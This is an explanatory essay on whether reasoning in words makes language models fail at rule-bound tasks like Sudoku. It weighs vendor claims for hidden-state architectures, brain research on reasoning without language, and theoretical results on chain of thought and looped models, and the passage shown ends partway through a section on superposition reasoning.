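# Does reasoning in natural language cause language models to fail at rule-bound tasks, and would other architectures fix it?

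## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting each small piece from everything before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The strongest models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, but their record on problems with strict rules is mixed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Apple researchers reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, and models of the same family then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI model from this family solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

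One explanation for language models' failures on rule-bound tasks, the language hypothesis, is that putting intermediate steps into words is itself a cause of errors. Rule-bound tasks are those, such as Sudoku, chess or formal proof, where anyone can check each step or answer exactly against stated rules. Advocates of the hypothesis usually add that a network with a different architecture (the plan by which its parts connect) would stop making those errors. Either claim could be true without the other. A new design might beat language models for reasons unrelated to language, or words might cause some errors while every available alternative causes just as many.

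### From text to token and back

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the list at each position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the name for networks that rely on attention in this way. The lists inside the stack are called hidden states. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

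This loop limits the model in two ways. First, the stack has a fixed number of layers, so the amount of computation behind each token is fixed. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun lists this "constant number of computational steps between input and output" as a weakness. Second, the hidden state at the top of the stack holds far more information than a single token, but a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer again only as the token the model chooses. Later positions can still use attention to read what the layers worked out at earlier ones, so the blog post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* slightly overstates the limit when it says that any concepts or strategies exist only within the computation and vanish at each step.

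Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, uses the loop. If a model is asked for 17 × 24 with no working, it has a single pass through its layers before it must begin the answer. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it gets a fresh pass for every token and can use the partial results it has written down. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "scratch space" for intermediate arguments and calculations. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write a lot of this text before answering.

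In hidden-state reasoning, the model still makes extra passes but doesn't write text between them. One method feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input. Another, the recurrent or looped model, applies the same layers repeatedly, so the network can compute for longer without more parameters (the numbers that training sets).

### A puzzle in which one digit spoils the rest

A four-by-four Sudoku shows the difficulty as well as an ordinary 81-cell one. Each row, column and two-by-two box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once.

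```
1 . | . 4
. 4 | . .
----+----
. . | 4 3
4 . | . 1
```

Suppose a solver fills the blanks in reading order. The first blank's row, column and box allow either 2 or 3, and the solver writes 3. The next blank must then be 2, and so must the first cell of the second row. Either 1 or 3 fits the third cell of that row. No digit fits the last cell, because the row already has 2 and 4 and the column has 1, 3 and 4. The solver has entered three digits that each looked legal between making the mistake and reaching the first sign of it.

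The grid already contained the information needed to avoid the mistake. The last column holds 4, 3 and 1, so the final cell of the second row has to be 2, which forces a 3 into the top row's third cell and a 2 into its second. A solver that looked there first would not have guessed, and one that did guess could still recover by noticing the clash and going back. A language model cannot erase a token, but it can write that the 3 was wrong and continue from a corrected grid. A good part of the dispute depends on whether models do this reliably, which experiments can test.

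### The argument as its advocates make it

The fullest version of the claim comes from Pathway (2026), a company developing a language model called BDH, or Dragon Hatchling, as a successor to the transformer. Its post of 17 March starts from the largely uncontroversial premise that every move in Sudoku must satisfy several rules at once, so a finished grid is easy to check but hard to produce.

The next premise is that language models turn every problem into text, whereas "Sudoku does not live in language". This is partly right, since the rules concern positions rather than meanings. But a string of 81 characters can completely state any Sudoku puzzle. The mismatch can make the work awkward without making it impossible, and Pathway itself calls the result "painfully inefficient".

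The next premise is that transformers commit to decisions early. According to Pathway, a transformer has roughly a thousand numbers of internal state per token, and each decision "gets locked in" as the text grows. Pathway's chief executive repeats the point in a TechRadar opinion piece, *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, saying that each word of output commits the model to a direction. A token does stay in the text permanently, but the model can overrule it in later text. And the thousand numbers describe only one position, while attention also gives the network access to all the earlier ones.

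Pathway infers from the small internal state that transformers cannot hold several candidate strategies in parallel, and so cannot reconsider an earlier move "without verbalizing every intermediate thought". If a model can reconsider by writing, as the quoted words imply, the objection is to how much it must write to do so. The claim about parallel candidates is a factual claim about what hidden states contain, and the post offers no experiment to test it.

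Pathway also anticipates the reply that a language model can write and run a program that solves Sudoku. The company regards this as escaping the game instead of understanding it. TechRadar's opinion piece adds that this works only where the rules are precise enough to express as an algorithm, but rule-bound tasks always meet that condition.

Pathway concludes that AI should reason in a larger space of hidden states and put only the outcome into words. As evidence, it cites BDH's score of 97.4% on very hard Sudokus, on which three older language models scored zero.

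LeCun's version of the claim is about search. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that an intelligent system needs one component to propose solutions and another to check them, and that a pure language model does neither and only produces the next token. He calls generating many answers and rating them "a very primitive form" of search. He argues that search should take place in "an abstract continuous representation space", as he believes it does in humans, rather than "in token space or language". Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him calling chain of thought a "very, very inefficient way" of getting language models to approach reasoning.

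LeCun's statements, though, give the language hypothesis only mixed support on rule-bound tasks. His 2024 slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. By October 2026 he was telling an audience in Seoul that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying the Korea Herald. His complaint there was about the physical world, which is much harder to predict than text. He proposes using world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, considers the opposition between language models and world models too binary, and treats language models as a degenerate special case of world models.

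Logical Intelligence, which makes the reasoning model Kona, takes a position closer to Pathway's. Its *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) grants that Sudoku is "fully describable in language" but considers it awkward to reason through in language. The company argues that language models commit to each token as they go and "cannot easily revise earlier decisions" when a conflict turns up later. On this view, the limit is structural, so more computation or more practice on Sudoku would not help.

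Kona uses an energy function, a learned score that is low when a candidate answer fits the problem. It proposes an entire grid, scores it, and adjusts the parts that break a rule. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, a university project on the same principle, give the adjustment as a formula. Leaving out a technical projection step, it is

z_new = z − α∇E(z; x)

where x is the puzzle, z is the current hidden state, E is the energy and α is the size of the step. The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the state downhill, towards a better fit. The system stops once the gradient is close to zero.

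Most of the claim's prominent advocates have a commercial interest in it. Pathway is developing BDH, and *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) was still presenting Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, as a champion of hidden-state reasoning in September. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds world models and says on its website that it believes "real intelligence does not start in language". A January 2026 press release from Logical Intelligence, the company behind Kona, also named him founding chair of its technical research board. Commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and the companies that sell transformers have them too, but they are a reason to look hard at comparisons that the vendors designed themselves.

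Some commercial claims have also become more modest. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Logical Intelligence's strategy chief said energy-based models should complement language models, not replace them. In August, Pathway promoted a newer model, BDH-CQ, on price. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored higher but cost far more to run. Lower running costs are useful, but they aren't evidence that reasoning in words causes mistakes.

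### Three readings of the hypothesis

"Language causes the errors" can mean at least three things, each implying a different fix, and advocates tend to switch between them. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) is more careful than most, listing discrete tokens and token-by-token generation as separate faults.

| Reading | A change that should help | A change that should not help by itself |
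|---|---|---|
| Words are the wrong code | Writing steps as symbols or program code, still token by token | Letting the model revise its steps while they stay in words |
| Choosing one discrete token loses information | Passing hidden states forward in place of tokens | Replacing words with code |
| Step-by-step generation cannot revise | Editing a whole draft, even a draft in words | Passing hidden states forward with no way back |

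Only the wrong-code reading is about language in the everyday sense. It predicts that a model will reason less well when it writes "the cell in row one, column two must be 2" than when it writes the same content in symbols.

The information-loss interpretation is based on a real difference in capacity. A choice from 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a thousand numbers, Pathway's figure, take up 16,000 bits at the common precision of 16 bits each. This difference doesn't establish how much of the extra capacity a Sudoku solver needs. When the solver in the example wrote 3, it discarded the fact that 2 was also possible, but it could have kept that fact by writing "2 or 3". In a full-size Sudoku, nine yes-or-no marks per cell record every remaining candidate, and text can hold all of these marks, though at some length.

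The no-revision reading has the best-known formula. LeCun supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that an error rate of 1% per token halves the chance of success about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% halves it about every 700. The algebra is correct, but the problem is the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired.

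Miranda proposes testing the formula against a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. If a solver on track goes wrong with probability e = 1% at each step, and one off track recovers with probability r = 10% at each step, then in the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time, or about 91%. Under LeCun's assumptions, with no recovery, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is less than one in 20,000. The recovery figures are only an illustration, and Miranda's post sets out an experiment without reporting results, but they show how much the prediction depends on whether models can repair their mistakes. Nothing in the formula is specific to words, so it would apply equally to a thousand lines of code or a thousand hidden-state updates if errors in them could not be repaired.

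### Rival causes

A model can fail at Sudoku for reasons that have little to do with any of these readings.

A model may fail because it has too little computation. If a puzzle takes fifty dependent deductions and the network must answer after one pass, its fixed number of layers may be too small. Written reasoning adds computation, so in this case reasoning in words would be part of the solution. A model that writes out its reasoning but stops too soon can fail in the same way.

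The model may misread the input. A language model usually receives a Sudoku as a line of characters, so vertically adjacent cells are nine places apart, and the tokeniser (the software that cuts up the text) may have merged neighbouring digits. A model that loses track of which digits share a column will break rules however it reasons. An experimenter can test for this by asking the model to list the contents of column four before it solves anything.

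Mistakes also lead to later mistakes. The wrong 3 in the small puzzle would have caused the same errors if it had been stored on paper, in a program's memory or in a hidden state. This explanation overlaps with the no-revision reading, which adds that the way language models generate text stops them from undoing the errors that follow.

Finally, the model may have had no training on the task. LeCun gives this explanation for some of the odder failures. LeCun and Manyika report his view that a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid because "it simply wasn't trained for a particular version of the question". Logical Intelligence also lists a related fault, which is that standard training rewards a good next token rather than a chain of steps that is correct from end to end. Different training could address that without changing the medium, the form that the intermediate steps take.

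### What a clean test needs

To test whether reasoning in words causes errors, an experimenter has to change only the medium of reasoning. The model would reason in sentences in some runs and in code, symbols or hidden states in others. The network, training data, amount of computation, puzzles and permission to go back and correct would stay the same. If the model still breaks more rules when it reasons in sentences, the medium is probably the cause, and the pattern across the groups indicates which reading of the claim is right.

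It is hard to compare reasoning in sentences fairly with reasoning in hidden states. A step that takes ten tokens in English takes ten passes through the network, but the same step might take one pass in hidden states. Allowing both models the same number of steps therefore favours the one that writes sentences, because it gets more passes, while allowing the same number of passes gives the hidden-state model more steps. The training also differs. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought methods need explicit supervision of the intermediate tokens, while their own method trains hidden-state steps from final answers alone, on problems of gradually increasing difficulty. A difference in results could therefore come from the training rather than the form of reasoning. In addition, a model trained on a large part of the internet has had far more training on sentences than on using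 its own hidden states as input. Training a small network from scratch removes that advantage, but the results provide less evidence about large models.

Commercial models make poor test subjects because outsiders often cannot tell what medium they reason in. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) separated rumours that the model loops its layers from rumours that it hides its chain of thought. Replacing written reasoning with hidden states would change how the model reasons, but hiding the text from customers does not.

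By this standard, the demonstrations used to sell new architectures do not test the language hypothesis. Logical Intelligence ran Kona beside several well-known language models and reported that it solved 96.2% of hard Sudokus, compared with 2% for the language models. The company had switched off code execution for the language models and given them no special training on Sudoku. Kona was trained on Sudoku, although the company says it learned the structure of the constraints without seeing solved puzzles. The company also argues that tuning the language models would have tested memorised patterns. Kona and the language models also differed in architecture, training objective, amount of computation and freedom to rework a whole grid. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, and the score cannot be used to work out how much each contributed. Pathway's comparison has a further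 weakness, because it sets the company's internal result beside figures for the language models from someone else's paper.

Two systems that both work without language can differ greatly in efficiency. Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained an energy function of a kind that dates from the 1980s and compared it with looped models on the same sort of hard Sudoku. The energy function trained at least a thousand times faster and matched the baseline looped models' best accuracy with less than 1/280 of the computation per puzzle. A gap between a wordless system and a language model is therefore not evidence that language caused the difference. Whittington also warns that these puzzles are too easy for judging whether a reasoning method will scale, since his system needed only 42 milliseconds of training to solve nearly all of them.

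## Evidence from human brains: thinking without language

Advocates of hidden-state reasoning often appeal to how people think. LeCun, for example, believes that humans search in an abstract continuous space, and some engineers have turned the idea into a design. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe language as a "low-dimensional projection" of thought, cite brain research in support, and argue that a robust reasoning system should keep the two separate, as humans do. Brain research provides fairly strong evidence on whether adults need language to reason, but much less on whether language makes reasoning worse.

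### Finding the language network

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes where neurons are more active. To find a person's language areas, researchers scan the person reading sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words, and look for places that respond more to the sentences. Both tasks involve recognising letters and sounding them out, so the difference mostly reflects word meaning and grammar. In most people, these areas are in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, report that the areas respond to speech, print and sign, and are active both when people understand language and when they produce it.

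Researchers locate the language network separately in each person because areas with other functions lie very close to it. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 38 articles on deduction and found consistent activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region long associated with language. People may deduce in language, or an area used for reasoning may lie next to one used for language. The activity could also come from reading the problem. According to *Seeing inferences*, activity in part of this region predicts when people grasp the logical form of the premises, even if they then draw the wrong conclusion.

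Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, tried to separate reading from reasoning. They scanned the brains of 15 students who judged whether one sentence followed from another. Some of these arguments depended on logical words (does "If Y then either not X or not Z" follow from "If both X and Z then not Y"?). Others depended on who did what to whom (does "Z was seen by Y taking X" follow from "It was X that Y saw Z take"?). The students also judged whether the same sentences were grammatical, and the researchers subtracted the brain activity measured during that task to remove the effect of reading.

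The who-did-what arguments activated the classical language areas, but the logical ones activated frontal areas that other studies link to managing subgoals and choosing between rules, and not the language areas. Monti and colleagues concluded that language's role in logic is limited to decoding the problem and putting the answer back into words. The logical arguments were harder (the students got 75% right, against 90% for the others), but if the students had been reasoning in language, the harder arguments should have activated the language areas more.

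Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, point out that the who-did-what task probably also engaged areas that respond to mental effort in general. In their own study, they located the language network in each of 29 adults, 17 to 23 of whom did each reasoning task. In one task, participants saw lists of numbers change, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged easy syllogisms ("if the block is large, it is blue; it is large; so it is blue") and harder ones that required reasoning backwards from "it is not blue". In the third, they picked the odd one out from several geometric patterns.

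Reading sentences instead of non-words raised the language network's response by 1.55, measured as percentage change in the scanner signal. Harder patterns raised it by 0.15 and harder syllogisms changed it by −0.04, and neither change differed reliably from zero. All the syllogisms produced a strong response, since participants had to read them. Working out a number rule raised the response by 0.26 over applying a known one. This increase was reliable, but the network still responded no more strongly than it did to non-words.

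Other parts of the brain did respond to the reasoning. Number rules and patterns engaged the multiple demand network, frontal and parietal areas that become active in many kinds of difficult task, while hard syllogisms engaged a separate set of areas. Fedorenko and colleagues' review reports that the language network is also largely "silent" during arithmetic and when people read computer code. However, fMRI is slow, and Kean and colleagues accept that it could miss a brief use of language.

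### Reasoning after severe language loss

A brain scan can't show whether someone could manage without an active area, or whether a weak response matters. Studies of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, address this more directly. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere. None could reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but all three could still do arithmetic that depends on order and nesting in a similar way.

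| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences, out of 100 (chance is 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Addition, out of 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication, out of 20 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division, out of 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtractions in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets that change the answer, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

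The men got a fair number of bracket sums wrong, but rarely by ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. S.A. and S.O. were also poor at processing number words, so they were probably not calculating in those words. The men used digits and had pencil and paper to record intermediate steps. Although they had lost the ability to use sentences, they could still use written notation, and the study did not test how well they would have done without it.

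Kean and colleagues gave reasoning tasks to two men with profound aphasia. One was S.A., aged 78, whose initials, age and medical history match those of the man in the 2005 study. He worked out 19 of 25 number rules, and the other man, G.S., worked out 39 of 40. Neither man's score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. Both also scored well above average for their age on a standard test of completing visual patterns. The two studies included only four men between them, and language loss this severe is rare, but one clear case is enough to show that a person can reason despite it.

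The patients might still have had an inner voice that they couldn't express. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* makes this less likely in general, because people with several types of aphasia did very badly at judging rhymes silently. But rhyming tests the sounds of words, not the grammar or meaning that someone might use to reason.

Conversely, Fedorenko and colleagues note that people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have close to typical language alongside intellectual disability. So although people who lose language may still be able to reason, fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

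Results from larger groups of patients are more mixed. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, used a card-sorting test in which people must discover the sorting rule and notice when it changes. About 70% of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but none of those patients had a severe language impairment. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well. The three men in the 2005 study fit this pattern, because they could still match most words to pictures. Their results show that arithmetic can survive the loss of grammar, but are weaker evidence on whether it can survive the loss of word meanings.

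Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage language areas and neighbouring reasoning areas together, so the two abilities may decline together without one depending on the other. A study of numerical skills gives this some support. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a comparison of 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia and 28 healthy people. Calculation was the patients' weakest numerical skill. Their overall numerical deficit remained after the researchers controlled for language performance, so something other than language loss probably contributed to it.

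Watumull raises another objection, based on linguistic theory, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself, instead of expressing them. This objection concerns what language is and gives no reason to doubt the patients' scores.

### What inner speech and notation add

People who can reason without language may still reason better with it. Psychologists test this by asking people to do a task while repeating "the" or reciting the days of the week, which makes it hard to talk silently to oneself. A comparison group does the same task with a distraction that involves no speech, such as tapping or listening for a tone. If only the speaking group does worse, inner speech was probably helping.

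*The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes an experiment of this type by Dunbar and Sussman, in which healthy people took the card-sorting test. When the rule first changed, people who had to keep speaking were more likely to go on following the old one, but people listening for tones were not. In other experiments, people alternate between tasks, such as adding and subtracting down a list. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* reports that alternating impairs people's performance more when they must also talk, and that tapping has no such effect.

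In these experiments, talking silently helped people avoid losing track of the current rule, which is close to the fault that critics find in language models. *Inner Speech* explains that silently repeating an item also helps people remember it, by keeping it fresh. Inner speech seems to improve task switching and self-control without being essential to either, according to *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning Tasks*.

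The experiments have weaknesses. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* finds that researchers use a wide variety of speaking tasks, which makes results hard to compare. Kean and colleagues object that many studies lack a control task of equal difficulty, and that repeating a syllable occupies the areas for producing and perceiving speech, not the language network. The second objection matters for a theory of the brain, but less for the comparison with machines, because people kept to the rules better when they were free to talk to themselves, whichever area was busy.

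Number words may matter most while people are learning. Varley and colleagues mention research that attributes limits in some Amazonian peoples' numerical thinking to their languages' lack of words for exact numbers. They also suggest that number words may help children acquire number concepts, even though adults can later calculate without them. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the word "nine" is more compact than a picture of nine objects, but so is the digit 9, which does not engage the language network. Kean and colleagues add that words, digits and diagrams all let people offload partial results, and that nobody yet knows whether words have any special advantage. Offloading partial results is essentially the reason to give a language model a scratch space, but this does not establish what the model should write there.

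### From people to machines

Brain research best supports one claim in the argument from human thought, that adults can do logic and arithmetic without the language network. The evidence on how people learn these skills is weaker. Fedorenko and colleagues discuss deaf children who grow up with little or no access to language, sometimes for years. These children can still learn mathematics and complex reasoning, but some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Language models learn most of what they know from text, so human learning may be a more relevant comparison for them than the adult brain.

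LeCun's version also requires wordless thought to be continuous, and neuroscience has not settled whether it is. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question whether people think in symbols, in patterns spread across many neurons, or in a mixture of the two. Kean and colleagues discuss theories based on spatial simulation, on templates from past experience, and on thoughts that resemble small symbolic programs that can handle probabilities. Monti and colleagues thought their scans fitted a theory of step-by-step rules better than one of spatial models. If people reason in something like a program, copying them would mean giving machines better symbols, which is a different proposal from hidden-state reasoning.

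None of this shows that language harms reasoning. Someone who can multiply 17 by 24 in their head is not worse at it with a pencil. Evidence of harm would have to come from tasks that people do worse because they use words. Such tasks exist, and deliberation hurts language models on some of them too, but the inner-speech experiments suggest that words help people keep track of rules.

Kean and colleagues suggest that sentences may be a poor format for formal inference because they are often vague or ambiguous. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* quotes a suggestion that the findings could inform the design of AI systems. Ordinary conversation can be ambiguous, but "the cell in row one, column two must be 2" has only one sensible reading. The remedy that Kean and colleagues cite, translating a problem into formal logic for a theorem prover, still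 requires the model to write tokens. It would support the idea that words are the wrong code, but not that models should stop writing their steps.

The comparison also treats a model's written reasoning as the equivalent of the brain's language network, though written reasoning is arguably closer to the pencil and paper that the men with aphasia used for their sums. A model already computes in hidden states before it writes each token, and Wang, Peng and colleagues themselves build on findings that those states can carry information about later tokens.

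The system that Wang, Peng and colleagues built follows the human analogy closely. One component advances a chain of hidden states, another turns them into text, and the text never goes back into the chain. The researchers trained it on grade-school word problems and compared it with ordinary written reasoning on three sizes of model and four test sets. Written reasoning was more accurate in every comparison. With the largest model, on the main test set, written reasoning solved 58.9% of problems at the first attempt and the hidden-state system solved 39.9%. With 128 attempts at each problem, written reasoning found a correct answer to 96.7% of them and the hidden-state system to 84.8%. The hidden-state system did need less computation, with about half as many passes through the network when using the smallest model.

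## Mathematical results on reasoning in words and in hidden states

Researchers can prove what a transformer design could compute if every parameter had the ideal value. These proofs support part of the case against language models, because they show that a transformer cannot do some computations if it answers without intermediate steps. But producing intermediate steps removes that limit, whether or not the steps are in words.

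### Why answering at once limits a transformer

Suppose five cups stand in the order A, B, C, D, E, and someone rearranges them many times. The first shuffle swaps the two leftmost cups, giving B, A, C, D, E. The second moves the last cup to the front, giving E, B, A, C, D. The third swaps the second and fourth cups, giving E, C, A, B, D. Keeping track is easy if you write down the order after each shuffle, because each new order depends only on the previous one and a single instruction.

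A model that must answer immediately cannot work through the list this way if there are more shuffles than layers. It could take fewer steps by merging neighbouring pairs in parallel, since two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. This would reduce 64 shuffles to 32, then 16, and give the overall rearrangement after six rounds. A thousand shuffles would take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

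Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. A few levels of gates can imitate one transformer layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the matching circuit's depth doesn't grow with the input. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such fixed-depth circuits can solve using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

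Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, report earlier proofs that transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. Such transformers therefore almost certainly cannot track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of shuffles, or decide whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another. This conclusion depends on unproved conjectures that most experts believe. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still listed it as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of operations grows no faster than some power of the input length.

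The TC⁰ result covers transformers whose internal numbers can use slightly more digits as the input gets longer. Real hardware uses a fixed number of digits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a tighter limit for transformers with this restriction. Without intermediate steps, such a transformer cannot tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

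### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer writing T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the rest of the layer computes the output. Once the model has written that output as a token, it runs through all its layers again to compute the next gate.

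The researchers tested this by training small transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the running order after each rearrangement did well. Because written steps also give a model more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same running orders without feeding them back in as text. Those models failed too, which suggests that the successful models needed to reuse their written results. Even shallow models without written steps did reasonably well on shorter lists of sums that wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock, which are easier to do in parallel.

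The number of steps also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the following for an input of length n and a transformer whose attention and other parts are slightly idealised.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Few or no further problems |
| About n | Tracking any system with a fixed set of states, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
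| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because so few texts of that length exist. If each step is a 0 or a 1, log₂ n steps allow only n possible texts, and a shallow circuit can try them all at once. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for the largest number of steps in the table is probably infeasible. They also credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier result of this kind, which showed that written steps let transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably could not solve otherwise.

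These theorems hold whether or not the tokens are English words. The tokens in Li and colleagues' proof are 0s and 1s, and the proof would work equally well if the model wrote "true" and "false". The results therefore cannot show whether words are a worse code than symbols. They do show that a model producing one token at a time can, in principle, solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

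Sudoku on arbitrarily large grids is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Unless one exists, no model that takes a polynomial number of steps will solve every such puzzle, whether the steps are words, code or hidden states.

### What loops and filler can do

If writing out reasoning helps because it gives a model more passes through its layers, other ways of adding passes should help too. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped model can in theory simulate written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) summarises the result as holding when both use the same number of repetitions, provided the written reasoning involves no random choices.

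Filler tokens are much weaker than written reasoning. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its working and did no better than when it answered directly. Each dot gives the network another position to compute at, so filler could help with a problem that needs a lot of parallel work. But a dot carries no result back to the first layer, so the longest chain of computation does not grow, and a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of dots still cannot go beyond TC⁰.

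Xu and Sato's theorems show that hidden-state reasoning can take fewer steps than written reasoning when some operations can run at the same time. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four can run at once, then two, then one. A model that writes one result per step needs seven steps, while a model that updates many hidden values together needs three. In general, the number of written steps grows with the total number of operations, and the number of hidden-state steps grows with the longest chain of operations that depend on each other. A Sudoku solver could similarly fill several cells in one pass if the deductions were independent.

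In the proofs, this saving requires the hidden-state model to have more parameters as the whole computation gets bigger, while the model that writes out its steps needs only enough to carry out a single operation. The hidden-state model also recomputes the entire sequence on each loop. Xu and Sato argue that the running times are still comparable, because writing tokens one by one leaves much of a modern chip idle.

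They trained small models to check the theory. On a list of 64 operations similar to the cup shuffles, a looped model had 0.8% accuracy with four loops and 100% with six, the number of rounds that merging in pairs requires. The writing model had 0.8% accuracy with 16 steps and 100% with 32. But the writing model did better on a task about editing one string into another, with 94.8% accuracy after 64 steps, compared with 90.7% for the looped model after eight loops.

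Xu and Sato also found an advantage for written steps. Some problems require estimating how many solutions exist, and the best-known methods try random candidates and count how many work. A language model can choose its tokens at random, so it can carry out such a method in writing. The hidden-state models that Xu and Sato define make random choices only when they produce output. Their proof that such models cannot compute some of these approximations assumes that certain counting problems have fast randomised methods but no fast methods without randomness. Nobody has proved that assumption, and many complexity theorists expect it to be false. Even if it is true, the advantage would come from the randomness, and a designer could also feed random numbers into hidden states.

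### Following many paths at once

Advocates such as Pathway say that hidden states can hold several candidate strategies in parallel. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for one problem. A model receives a list of one-way links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination can be reached from the starting point. In the network below, which has six links, the model must determine whether A leads to F or to H.

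```
A → B → D
A → C → E → F
G → H
```

Zhu and colleagues give each point its own direction in the space of hidden states, at right angles to all the others. We write u_A for the vector (list of numbers) that represents A, u_B for the one that represents B, and so on. The hidden state after each step is the sum of the vectors for all the points reached so far, scaled to length 1.

| Step | Points reached | Hidden state |
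|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | u_A |
| 1 | A, B, C | (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/√5 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E + u_F)/√6 |

At each step, the model attends to every link that starts at a point already in the sum and adds the point at the link's other end. After three steps, the hidden state's overlap with F is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Its overlap with H is zero, so the model answers F.

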